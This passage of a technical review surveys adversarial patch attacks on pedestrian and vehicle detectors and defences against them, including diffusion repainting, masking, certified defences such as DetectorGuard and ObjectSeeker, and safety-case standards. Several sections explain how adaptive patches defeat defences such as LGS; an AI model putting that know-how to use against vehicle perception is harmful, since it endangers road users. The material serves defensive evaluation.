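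Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, repaint the image instead. Their defence, DisPatch, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise:

1. Lay a checkerboard of 32 × 32 squares over the image.
2. Erase all the white squares and let the model fill them in from the black ones, then do the reverse.
3. Combine the newly painted squares into a complete second image.
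4. Compare the two images pixel by pixel and sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
5. In the original, replace only the pixels that changed a lot.

DisPatch's model learned from normal photographs, so it repaints a coat roughly as it was but replaces an adversarial pattern with something more ordinary. Against the AdvPatch attack, it raised YOLOv3's AP50 from 49.8% to 90.3%. When Ma and colleagues filmed a person with a printed patch, YOLOv3's confidence was at or below 0.9, or its box was badly placed, in 80 to 100% of frames without the defence and 17 to 26% with it. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre processor, which is too slow for driving. Ma and colleagues recommend it mainly for recorded surveillance video.

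### What fits into a frame

The table compares accuracy in detecting people under AdvPatch. The wavelet filter's "before" value comes from a Faster R-CNN that had already been adversarially trained with faint noise.

| Defence | Accuracy before and after | Added time per frame | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBCAT, Faster R-CNN | 37% → 78% | none | any |
| Wavelet filter, one filtered image | 55% → 79% | 0.8 ms | RTX 3080 |
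| Wavelet filter, four versions of the image | 55% → 88% | 34 ms | RTX 3080 |
| DisPatch, YOLOv3 | 50% → 90% | 320 ms | A100 |
| PatchBlock, YOLOv4 | 14% → 93% | 782 ms | Jetson Orin |

The rows for PBCAT and the wavelet filter show results under adaptive attacks, while those for DisPatch and PatchBlock show results under fixed patches, which are easier to resist.

Only adversarial training and the single-image filter are realistic at 30 frames per second. The filter would take longer on an embedded chip than on a desktop card, but even if it took ten times as long, it would need only 8 ms. PatchBlock could suit a security camera that analyses one frame per second.

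The PatchBlock and DisPatch papers give no memory figures. DisPatch must keep a complete image generator in memory alongside the detector, so it is too large for the smallest devices. PatchBlock needs no second neural network, so it probably uses far less memory.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Most papers test their defence on their own choice of patches, sizes and detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 published defences on a common dataset of 94,000 images. The researchers made 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, and applied them to people in test photographs under common placement rules. The comparison omits PatchBlock, DisPatch and PBCAT, but includes several of the defences that the developers of those three used for comparison.

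Without a defence, the average AP50 for people was 31%. NutNet, which masks blocks that a small network cannot reconstruct well, raised it to 77%. *PAD* (2024), which uses a large segmentation network to find patches and blacks them out, reached 76% but took about 30 seconds per image. Jedi reached only 59%. Ma and colleagues had found Jedi ahead of NutNet, at 83% to 81%, on three detectors and three attacks. A ranking based on a few patches can therefore easily change in a broader test.

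The study also casts doubt on the common practice of scoring defences by how accurately they locate the patch. NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, located them most accurately, but NutNet protected the object detectors better despite only average accuracy. A rough mask can be enough if it disrupts the patch's pattern, and even a precise mask may fail if it leaves part of the pattern visible.

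Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to defences learning from noisy patches and not recognising other kinds of pattern. They found that natural-looking patches contain about as much fine detail as noisy ones, so detail alone does not explain the difference. Retraining on the new dataset supports their explanation, as it raised the score of SAC, another defence that masks patches, from 4% to 71% against a type of patch absent from its training data. However, a similar defence improved only from 18% to 22% against the same type.

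### Attacks designed for the defence

An attacker who knows about a removal defence can add a term to the optimisation that makes the patch harder to find. The next table combines two studies of Faster R-CNN. The middle column gives the average score for detecting people in Zheng and colleagues' tests with fixed patches. The last column gives the score that Zhang and colleagues measured when they adapted AdvPatch to each defence.

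| Defence | Fixed patches | Adaptive AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% |
| NAPGuard | 86% | 47% |
| LGS | 81% | 25% |
| Jedi | 68% | 64% |
| SAC | 66% | 58% |

The two defences that worked best against fixed patches were the worst against adaptive ones. LGS, which smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness, did worse than no defence. The columns cover different sets of attacks, so the exact differences mean little, but Zheng and colleagues also found LGS easy to bypass because an attacker only has to make the patch smoother. Jedi's score fell only slightly, probably because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens it. All four defences failed against adaptive clothing patterns, with scores below 5%.

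PAD and a defence based on a diffusion model held up relatively well in the adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues. They attribute this to PAD's complexity and the diffusion model's randomness, which make it hard to calculate how each pixel affects the result. This is weak evidence that the defences are robust, because an attacker with a better way to estimate that effect could still defeat them.

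Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch against one kind of adaptive attack, which also rewards a patch for looking the same after DisPatch repaints it. This goal conflicted with fooling the detector, and the patch became much less harmful even to an unprotected detector. DisPatch kept YOLOv3's score at 90 to 91%. Other adaptive attacks may work better.

The wavelet filter catches high-contrast patterns but misses low-contrast ones. When Zhang and colleagues limited a patch to brightness levels between 0.415 and 0.585, an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the filter scored only 59%. Training the detector against faint noise helps against these weaker patterns. With a detector trained this way, the score was still 88% under the most successful of three adaptive attacks.

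Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for this combination, but it is flawed, so the case for the combination rests on the experiments. They prove that small pixel changes produce only small wavelet values, and conclude that small wavelet values must come from small pixel changes. This doesn't follow, because painting an area a uniform colour can change its pixels a great deal, yet the wavelet values inside it are zero.

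### When the defence hides a pedestrian

A removal defence processes every frame, though almost none contain an attack. A coat with bold stripes of brightness 0.2 and 0.6 has the same contrast as the adversarial pattern in the wavelet example, so the filter blurs it too. Zhang and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless as long as they affect only the clothing, because a detector can recognise a person without it. False alarms become dangerous at coarse scales, where the filter can treat a person's outline as a pattern and mask the whole person.

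PAD was among the best defences on digital images, but many others outperformed it when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches. PAD removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and black them out. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Jedi lowered the AP50 of the hardened YOLOv8 from 66% to 49% even without an attack.

Repainting damages the image less than masking does, but it can also erase people. In DisPatch, a distant pedestrian may fit inside one square of the checkerboard, which the model then fills with background. Ma and colleagues saw small objects disappear when they used larger squares. DisPatch also has no "no patch found" result, because its sorting step always divides the pixels into two groups. PatchBlock similarly treats a fixed share of blocks as suspicious in every image.

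A patch defence can cause more missed detections than it prevents, even if it rarely hides pedestrians without patches. Suppose it reveals 60 of every 100 pedestrians whom a patch would have hidden, but hides one in 1,000 pedestrians without patches whom the detector would have found. It prevents more misses than it causes only if more than about one pedestrian in 600 wears a working patch, and the share on public roads is surely far lower.

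A safer design runs the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and keeps the boxes from both. Zhang and colleagues merge the results from the unfiltered image and three filtered ones. If the filter masks a pedestrian, the detector can still find that person in the original. However, the detector must run at least one extra time per frame, and false alarms from any version reach the planner. This design also can't stop a patch that creates a phantom object, because it keeps the phantom's box from the original image.

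## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Patch filters such as LGS can fail against a patch designed to defeat them, and so could any other defence tested only against known attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including ones nobody has invented yet.

For a detector, such a proof usually concerns one object in one image. It might show, for example, that no square patch covering 1% of the image, whatever its pattern and position, can make the detector miss a particular cyclist. The proof's value depends on the limit placed on the attack and on what counts as detecting the cyclist, since a box that touches only an elbow may be enough. Certified recall is the share of labelled objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. The proof can fail for an object even when no attack within the limit would succeed, because the calculation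 can be too pessimistic.

### Carrying intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it combines positive weights with the lower bounds of their inputs and negative weights with the upper bounds:

$$\underline{z}=\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,\underline{x}_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,\overline{x}_i+c,$$

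where $c$ is the bias. Swapping the bounds gives the highest possible value. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both bounds.

Suppose a layer receives the features $a=2$ and $b=1$, and each may change by up to 0.1. One neuron computes $u=a-b$. Because $b$ has a negative weight, the lower bound of $u$ uses the largest value of $b$, giving 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, and the upper bound uses the smallest, giving 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. A second neuron computes $v=a+b$, which lies between 2.8 and 3.2. The output layer computes the score $v-u-1.9$, and the detector reports an object if the score is positive. The score is 0.1 when the features are unchanged, but its lower bound is 2.8 − 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.3, so the detection is not certified.

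The bounds are correct but too wide. Since $v-u$ equals $2b$, the score cannot fall below −0.1. The method combines the highest $u$ with the lowest $v$, which cannot occur together because both depend on the same features. The extra width tends to grow from layer to layer. However, the method is fast, needing only two passes through the network to find the bounds, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022).

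### Cheng's robust loss

Cheng builds these intervals into the training of PIXOR's head for the critical area. The calculation starts three layers before the output, where every feature may change by up to $\xi$. It produces a lower and an upper bound for the confidence $p$ and for each of the other outputs $o_k$. For a cell at the centre of a labelled car, the robust loss is

$$\max(\alpha-\underline{p},0)+\frac12\sum_{k=2}^{7}\Big[\max(|\underline{o}_k-g_k|-\delta_k,0)+\max(|\overline{o}_k-g_k|-\delta_k,0)\Big].$$

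When $\xi=0$, the two bounds coincide, and this becomes the tolerance loss used to train the boxes. In a cell without a car, the upper bound of the confidence must stay below the threshold $\alpha$.

If the robust loss is zero, even the lowest possible confidence reaches the threshold, and both bounds of every other output are within tolerance, so any value between them is too. The detector therefore still finds the car and draws an acceptable box for any input whose features differ from those of the training example by at most $\xi$ (Lemma 2).

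The limit in the lemma applies to changes in features deep inside the network, so engineers can't use it to work out how much rain or how many false lidar points the detector tolerates. Starting the interval calculation at these features keeps the intervals narrow, but it doesn't show how much the earlier layers amplify a change in the scene.

The test was also very limited. With $\xi=0.001$ and all tolerances at 0.01, Cheng found that the robust loss was already zero for some networks after ordinary training, so it had nothing to correct in them. Cheng notes that a larger $\xi$ would force the network to adapt, but reports no results for one. A limit of 0.001 is also too small to cover most bit flips. In an FP32 feature between 1 and 2, only flips in the lowest 14 of the 23 fraction bits stay within it, and these are the least likely to matter.

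The published code has another flaw, in the last of its three layers. In the first two, it matches the bounds to the signs of the weights as described above. In the last, it passes only the lower bounds through the weights to get the "minimum" output, and only the upper bounds to get the "maximum". This is guaranteed to give valid bounds only if no weight is negative, which the code does not ensure.

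In the example, the lower bounds alone give a score of 2.8 − 0.8 − 1.9 = 0.1, and the upper bounds alone give 3.2 − 1.2 − 1.9 = 0.1. Because the two scores are equal, the code would treat the score as constant and certify the object, although reducing $b$ to 0.9 makes the object disappear. Lemma 2 is unaffected, and treating the last layer like the other two would fix the code. But a zero loss from this code doesn't prove that the lemma's condition holds. The condition may well hold for changes as small as 0.001, but someone would have to recalculate the bounds to find out.

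### The worst IoU in a range of boxes

Intervals can also be applied to the pixel values of the input image. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that finds the runway during a landing approach. Existing verification software first calculates a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. The paper adds a step that finds the lowest IoU any box within those ranges can have with the true box.

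Moving an edge of an overlapping box further from its true position lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and each predicted edge can be up to 10 pixels off. The worst box is then 80 × 80 pixels, centred in the true box, with an IoU of 0.64.

Interval arithmetic on the IoU formula gives a much lower bound because it combines the smallest possible overlap, 6,400 pixels, with the largest possible predicted area, 14,400 pixels, although no single box has both. The bound is 6,400/(10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400) = 0.36, so the box would fail a threshold of 0.5 that it actually meets.

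The tests used 40 synthetic images of one airport and the same threshold of 0.5. The table gives the share of boxes certified when every pixel may change independently.

| Largest change per pixel | Interval arithmetic for IoU | Exact worst IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
| 0.0006 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |

Both columns use CROWN, which tracks approximate linear relations between layers. Plain interval bound propagation certified no boxes, even though the network has only six layers with weights.

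If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, which is less than the camera's rounding error. The method worked better for uniform changes in brightness, certifying 67% of boxes for a shift of 0.008, or about two levels.

The network outputs one box and no confidence score. Cohen and colleagues leave non-maximum suppression and YOLO to future work. Their results are more useful for finding weak spots. Under a slight change in brightness, for example, the worst-case IoU in one landing approach fell to 0.34 when the aircraft was still far from the runway. They also combined their results with those of another study, on a network that locates the runway's corners. For every image to pass, that network could tolerate a change of only 0.00000001 per pixel, which would also limit the guarantee for the whole system.

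### Medians over noisy copies

Smoothing treats the detector as a black box, so it also works with large networks. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proceed as follows:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Remove most of the noise with a denoising network and run the detector on every copy.
3. Sort the boxes by class and location, so that boxes for the same object line up across the copies.
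4. Output the median of each coordinate.

An attacker who alters the original image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The added noise hides most of this shift, so the share of copies that produce a given output can change only to a limited extent. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\varepsilon$ the largest allowed change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. After any such attack, the median lies between these two percentiles of the original outputs:

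$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.36$, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If they put the left edge of a pedestrian's box at pixels 196 and 205, no attack within the limit can move the median outside that range. A mean would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few boxes on the far side of the image can pull it a long way.

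Two thousand copies are only a sample, so the method uses slightly wider percentiles that bound the true ones with 99.999% confidence. The ranges don't depend on labels, so in principle a vehicle could calculate them while driving.

The loss of accuracy is severe. Smoothing lowered the AP50 of YOLOv3 on COCO from 48.7% to 31.9% without any attack, and the certified AP50 was 4.2%. An actual attack reduced recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the true robustness is much better than the guarantee, but the attack may also have been weak, since it estimated its direction from only five noisy copies at each step.

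The limit is also small. A COCO image of 640 × 480 pixels has 921,600 colour values, and a change of 0.36 spread evenly over them alters each by a tenth of a brightness level. Concentrated on a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, the same change alters each value by less than three levels, far less than a printed patch would. Finally, each frame requires 2,000 runs of the detector, which take 20 seconds at 10 ms per run. A car at 50 km/h travels 278 metres in that time.

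### DetectorGuard

Patch certificates let the attacker choose any pixel values but only within a limited area. *CrossCert* (2024), a paper on classifiers, distinguishes certified recovery, in which the correct result survives the attack, from certified detection, in which the system may raise an alarm instead. The object detection defence by Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, gives the weaker guarantee, that the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm:

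1. An ordinary detector draws its boxes.
2. A second network calculates a grid of features, each of which depends on only 33 × 33 pixels of the image.
3. A classifier slides a window over the grid and adds up the evidence for each class. It sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can't use it to outweigh the evidence elsewhere.
4. The system marks the places with strong evidence of any object and removes the marks that the ordinary detector's boxes explain.
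5. If a large cluster of marks remains, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise it outputs the ordinary boxes.

The guarantee holds because each feature in the second network depends on only a small part of the image. In an image of 416 × 416 pixels, a patch of 32 × 32 can affect at most 8 features in each direction, or 64 of 2,304. An attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the evidence from these features to zero. The certification algorithm sets that evidence to zero for every patch position in turn and checks whether a large cluster remains inside the object's true box. If one always remains, no patch of this size can hide the object without triggering an alarm.

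When the second network misses an object, the system keeps the ordinary box, so accuracy falls only slightly. On KITTI driving images, YOLOv4's AP50 fell from 93.1% to 92.4%. The time per image rose from 55.8 to 56.2 ms with two graphics processors working in parallel, and would be about 101 ms with one.

The certified recall on KITTI was 30.6% for patches far from the object, 10.9% for nearby ones and 2.1% for patches on the object. The system raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean images, about one every two seconds at 30 frames per second. An attacker could trigger more, for instance with a picture of a pedestrian that only the second network recognises.

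### ObjectSeeker

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, avoid alarms by covering up the patch without having to find it:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, black out one side and run an ordinary detector on the rest, then do the same with the other side. This gives 120 masked images.
3. Run the detector on the original image too.
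4. Discard a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original.
5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

If a patch is on a pedestrian's left shoulder, one of the vertical lines may pass just to the right of the patch. Blacking out everything left of that line removes the whole patch and leaves most of the pedestrian visible, so the detector has a good chance of finding the rest.

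An attacker can still control the boxes from the original image and try to get the good box discarded in step 4. Suppose the pedestrian covers 40 × 100 pixels and the detector finds the right-hand 30 × 100 in the masked image. To remove this box, the attacker needs another one that covers more than 60% of it, or 1,800 pixels. But that box then stays in the output and covers at least 45% of the pedestrian. For a box $m$ from a masked image and a true box $g$, the general guarantee is that some final box covers more than

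$$\frac{0.6\,|m|-|m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

of the object, where $|m\setminus g|$ is the part of $m$ outside the true box. The certification algorithm checks every patch position and looks for a masked image that removes the patch and makes this value exceed a chosen minimum.

The table compares the two defences, both using the detector YOLOR, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. An object counts as certified if any part of it stays detected, whatever the class. For DetectorGuard, an object also counts as certified if the defence raises an alarm.

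| Patch position | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 33% | 62% | 14% | 45% |
| Close to it | 25% | 50% | 8% | 32% |
| On it | 12% | 22% | 3% | 18% |

ObjectSeeker can also guarantee an object's class, but this lowers its certified recall by about three percentage points and its AP50 on clean VOC images from 94.3% to 92.9%.

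The last row is the most relevant to a pedestrian wearing a patch. Its threshold is lenient, because a box around one foot would count, which falls far short of Cheng's requirement S2. When Xiang and colleagues required ObjectSeeker to cover more of the object, certified recall for patches on the object dropped sharply, because a patch in the middle leaves little of the object on either side. For patches far from the object, about 50% of VOC objects still met an IoU threshold of 0.5.

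One mask can't reliably remove two patches in different places. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried all pairs of 40 masks against two smaller patches, and the certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1%. Even that figure isn't fully proven, because they checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions on 200 images.

The standard version can do badly when an image contains several patches. In *PAD*'s tests, ObjectSeeker sometimes did worse than no defence, and Ma and colleagues also found it much weaker. But Zheng and colleagues found that a second patch caused hardly any loss, possibly because they used masks designed for two patches. They give no result for three, and note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

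Defences without a proof often work better than certified ones against published patches. In one test with a single patch on YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker raised the AP50 for people from 32% to 69%, while NutNet, which has no proof, raised it to 87%. However, the objects ObjectSeeker certifies stay detected even if the attacker redesigns the patch.

Newer patch certificates also use masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the network misclassifies or labels differently under different masks. The method checks predicted labels, so an object detector would need a further step to connect it to bounding boxes. *CertMask* (2025) is designed to use an optimal set of masks. *MRCert* (2026) is designed to certify inputs that already contain a patch, which matters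 because a vehicle has no clean copy of the scene for comparison.

### From certified images to a moving car

DetectorGuard's and ObjectSeeker's certificates require an object's true bounding box, so engineers can only calculate them on labelled images. On the road, no one can tell whether the pedestrian ahead is among the certified objects. The certified recall on a test set is a reasonable estimate for similar scenes, but certified recall could be much lower at night, when the detector misses more people even without a patch.

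A certificate also applies only to the exact network it was calculated for. Quantising the detector to INT8 changes its outputs, so engineers have to repeat the calculation on the version they deploy. A bit flip in a weight invalidates the certificate until the computer reloads the correct value.

The 1% limit on patch size is fairly realistic for a single printed sheet. In an image 640 pixels on a side, such a patch is 64 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 40 cm wide reaches that size only when it is about 6 metres from the camera, which is too close for a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h to stop. The proofs are stricter than necessary in one respect, because they allow colours that no printer can produce.

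But attackers don't have to keep to the limit on patch size. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) enlarges its patch whenever progress stalls, and its patches typically covered 8.3% of the image. If an adversarial pattern covers all of a person's clothes, ObjectSeeker may have no clean part to detect. The threat model doesn't cover attacks on stereo depth and thermal cameras. Neither patch defence limits the number of phantom objects.

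On embedded hardware, ObjectSeeker's main problem is delay. Xiang and colleagues used eight graphics processors, along with other optimisations, to reach 40 ms per image, but a car's computer may have only one. At 10 ms per run, the 121 runs take 1.2 seconds. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defence to only some frames. If a second processor did the checking, the ordinary detector could process the rest. A pedestrian with a patch who steps into view just after a check begins would then remain hidden for up to 2.4 seconds, the length of two checks. A car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance of 23 metres.

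## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

A certificate against adversarial patches, a 50-fold reduction in silent errors and a good score in fog usually come from three different networks. A carmaker needs a safety case, which is a structured argument connecting such results to the overall claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the work in building one is finding results that don't support the claims based on them.

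### Which standard covers which cause

When a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the cause determines which standard applies.

| Cause of the miss | Standard |
|---|---|
| A neutron flips a bit in a weight | ISO 26262 |
| Fog hides the pedestrian from a working camera | ISO 21448 |
| The pedestrian wears an adversarial patch | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The training images contained too few wheelchair users | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

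ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures. It does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works without faults, so a detector that cannot detect objects in fog could still comply. The current edition dates from 2018. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the hardware part's next edition.

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards from inadequate specifications or performance. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers (ISO, 2022). ISO only began the working-draft phase of the second edition in July 2026.

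For attacks, ISO (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. The standard prescribes no particular technology, according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), so it doesn't specify which patch defence a carmaker should use. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. HORIBA MIRA, in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), expected two companion documents, one on assurance levels and one on testing, in early 2026.

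ISO/PAS 8800 is the newest of the four. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), so it overlaps with both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its scope does not mention attacks. One chapter covers assurance arguments, including the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. But the document does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks, so engineers still have to justify how many fault injections or foggy images are enough. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a project, begun in June, on applying it to practical cases (*Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*).

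The cause of a failure determines which standard covers it, even when the wrong output is identical. A striped fence that happens to confuse a stereo camera falls under ISO 21448, while the same stripes on an attacker's trailer fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A team that works through one standard at a time can easily test the same failure twice or leave it to someone else.

Conventional aviation software assurance traces code back to requirements, which doesn't work for millions of learned weights. A 2020 European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, therefore proposed "learning assurance", which adds evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the network performs on new inputs.

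### Goals, context and evidence

Geissler and colleagues built a small safety case around range restriction, and its structure is typical. The top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. Three subgoals support it: the system detects critical soft errors, mitigates them, and does not make the remaining errors more severe. Evidence, mostly from fault injection, supports each subgoal. Seven context statements specify the conditions under which the argument holds.

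An engineer who wants to reuse the argument for an embedded detector has to check every one of these conditions.

| Condition in the argument | Does it hold for an embedded detector? |
|---|---|
| The network is a pretrained classifier | No, because a detector also outputs box coordinates |
| A suitable separate dataset exists for setting the bounds | Usually, if it includes rare scenes |
| The user has defined "sufficiently safe" | Only once someone sets a target |
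| The probability of a soft error is known | Only with radiation data for that chip |
| Simulated bit flips represent real soft errors | Often for memory, but not for a GPU's control logic |
| Numbers have eight exponent bits | Yes for FP32 and BF16, no for FP16 and INT8 |
| A fallback or rerun handles infinity and NaN | Only if the vehicle has the time or a second system |

In the traffic-camera test, Geissler and colleagues assessed the severity of errors by sorting the classes into vulnerable road users, vehicles and background. An error had a severity of 1 if it moved an object to a less vulnerable group, such as from pedestrian to car, and 0 otherwise. Without protection, about 40% of the silent errors from weight faults and nearly 80% of those from neuron faults were dangerous by this rule. Range restriction did not raise these shares, so it made dangerous errors rarer along with harmless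 ones. However, a phantom pedestrian on an empty road has a severity of 0 under this rule, although a car may brake hard for it.

A diagram of goals and evidence can look complete when a step is missing. Cheng and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the argument about enlarged pedestrian boxes, and the goal followed only after they added the premise that every label contains the whole pedestrian. Without that premise, a popular rule for combining evidence would still have assigned 100% confidence to the goal, given 100% confidence in each of the two original pieces of evidence. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a combined figure is only an upper bound on the confidence that the evidence justifies.

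### The risk formula

Geissler and colleagues calculate the risk from hardware faults by adding up all fault types $i$:

$$P_{\mathrm{loss}}(i)=P_{\mathrm{failure}}(i)\big[(1-P_{\mathrm{detection}}(i))+(1-P_{\mathrm{mitigation}}(i))\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Risk}=\sum_i P_{\mathrm{loss}}(i)\cdot\mathrm{Severity}(i).$$

Suppose the system detects 99% of faults and repairs 98% of those it detects. The bracket is then 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The exact probability that a fault goes unrepaired is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. The bracket is slightly too high because it also applies the 2% repair-failure rate to the 1% of faults that the system never detects.

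It is therefore an upper bound, so it never understates the risk. The bound is close to the exact value when protection is good but useless when protection is poor. With 50% detection and 40% repair, the bracket gives 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, while the exact value is 0.8.

Which measurements go into the formula matters more than this approximation. For detection, Geissler and colleagues use the share of out-of-range alarms that coincided with a real error, but the formula requires the share of errors that triggered an alarm. For weight faults the two are nearly equal, at about 99% or more. For neuron faults in VGG-16 they are 83% and 100% respectively, so using the first would make the protection look worse than it is. In a network with few false alarms but many missed errors, the same substitution would make the protection look better than it is.

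### A hardware budget

The next calculation is for a hypothetical chip. It combines an assumed 5,000 FIT of raw bit flips in the weight memory with the highest corruption rate that Qutub and colleagues measured for weight faults and the 50-fold reduction that Geissler and colleagues achieved.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bit flips | assumed | 5,000 FIT |
| Flips that corrupt an image | × 4.2% | 210 FIT |
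| Left after range restriction | ÷ 50 | 4.2 FIT |

ASIL D, the strictest automotive level, has a target of 10 FIT. In a fleet of one million cars that each drive for an hour a day, 210 FIT means about 77 corrupting faults a year, and 4.2 FIT means one or two. The detector seems to meet the target with room to spare, but the calculation leaves out a lot:

- The 50-fold reduction comes from image classifiers. Even if the detector could use the whole 10 FIT, it would need a 21-fold reduction. The best method for the transformer detector Lite-DETR reduced faulty detections from neuron faults only ninefold, and a ninefold reduction here would leave 23 FIT.
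- The target applies to the whole braking function. The camera, the power supply and the brake controller all need a share of the 10 FIT.
- At 30 frames per second, an hour's drive has 108,000 frames, and a flipped weight that spares one image may corrupt a later one. The share of flips that ever do damage could therefore exceed 4.2%.
- The 4.2% counts any change in the number of misses or false alarms. Losing a parked car 80 m away counts as much as losing a child in the critical area.
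- Permanent faults and errors in the chip's logic are missing, and so is altitude. At Lake Titicaca, where Fleck and colleagues calculated nine times the sea-level rate, 4.2 FIT would become 38.

Some of these omissions make the result too optimistic and others make it too pessimistic, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The budget is most useful for identifying which number to measure next, which here is the reduction factor on the actual detector.

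### Attacks have no failure rate

No fixed value of $P_{\mathrm{failure}}$ describes attackers, because they respond to how well a chip is protected. They may give up if an attack is too difficult, or repeat it every day once it works. Neutrons, by contrast, strike the chip at the same rate however well engineers protect it.

A high success rate is less reassuring for a defence against adversarial patches than for one against random hardware faults. If a defence stops 99% of patches, an attacker who tries 300 independent designs at home on a copy of the detector has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to print only that one. A published pattern can also affect every car with the same software on the same day, whereas neutrons hit cars independently.

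Engineers working to ISO/SAE 21434 rate how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do. A printed patch requires little equipment, and public YOLO weights reduce the knowledge an attacker needs. The heat attack on thermal cameras requires knowing details of the camera's image processing. Engineers can use these ratings to decide where to focus their effort, but they can't add them to a FIT budget.

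A certified defence fits into a safety case better than a success rate does, because its guarantee holds however often attackers try. But if the certificate covers only 18% of pedestrians against a patch of a given size, the safety case needs another argument for the remaining 82% and for larger patches.

### A complete example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers say it must never be used in a real vehicle. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a small YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects detections that look unlike the training data. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

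The conditions of use are deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a clean camera, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 pieces of documentation. They follow AMLAS, a University of York method that covers requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

According to the hazard analysis, both missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly can be fatal. As Cheng also argued for driver assistance, the driver can compensate for a miss but hardly for needless braking. The severity rule in the traffic-camera study would not have covered needless braking, so severity has to come from the vehicle's function and can't be copied from another safety case.

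Borg and colleagues turned the two hazards into numerical limits and tested the detector against them on about 209,000 simulated images it had not trained on.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

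The detector alone reported too many false positives, many of them triggered by pyramids. The safety cage fixed this but also rejected many real pedestrians. Within 80 m, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but in their test results they compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3%.

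Another problem is that 92% of the correct detections that the cage rejected were of a construction worker, the only adult man in these images. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of the images within 50 m, although one of its requirements is to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the results for children separately because the detector had most difficulty with them, and found that these results met the limits. They did not do the same for the worker, whom SMIRK missed because of the cage.

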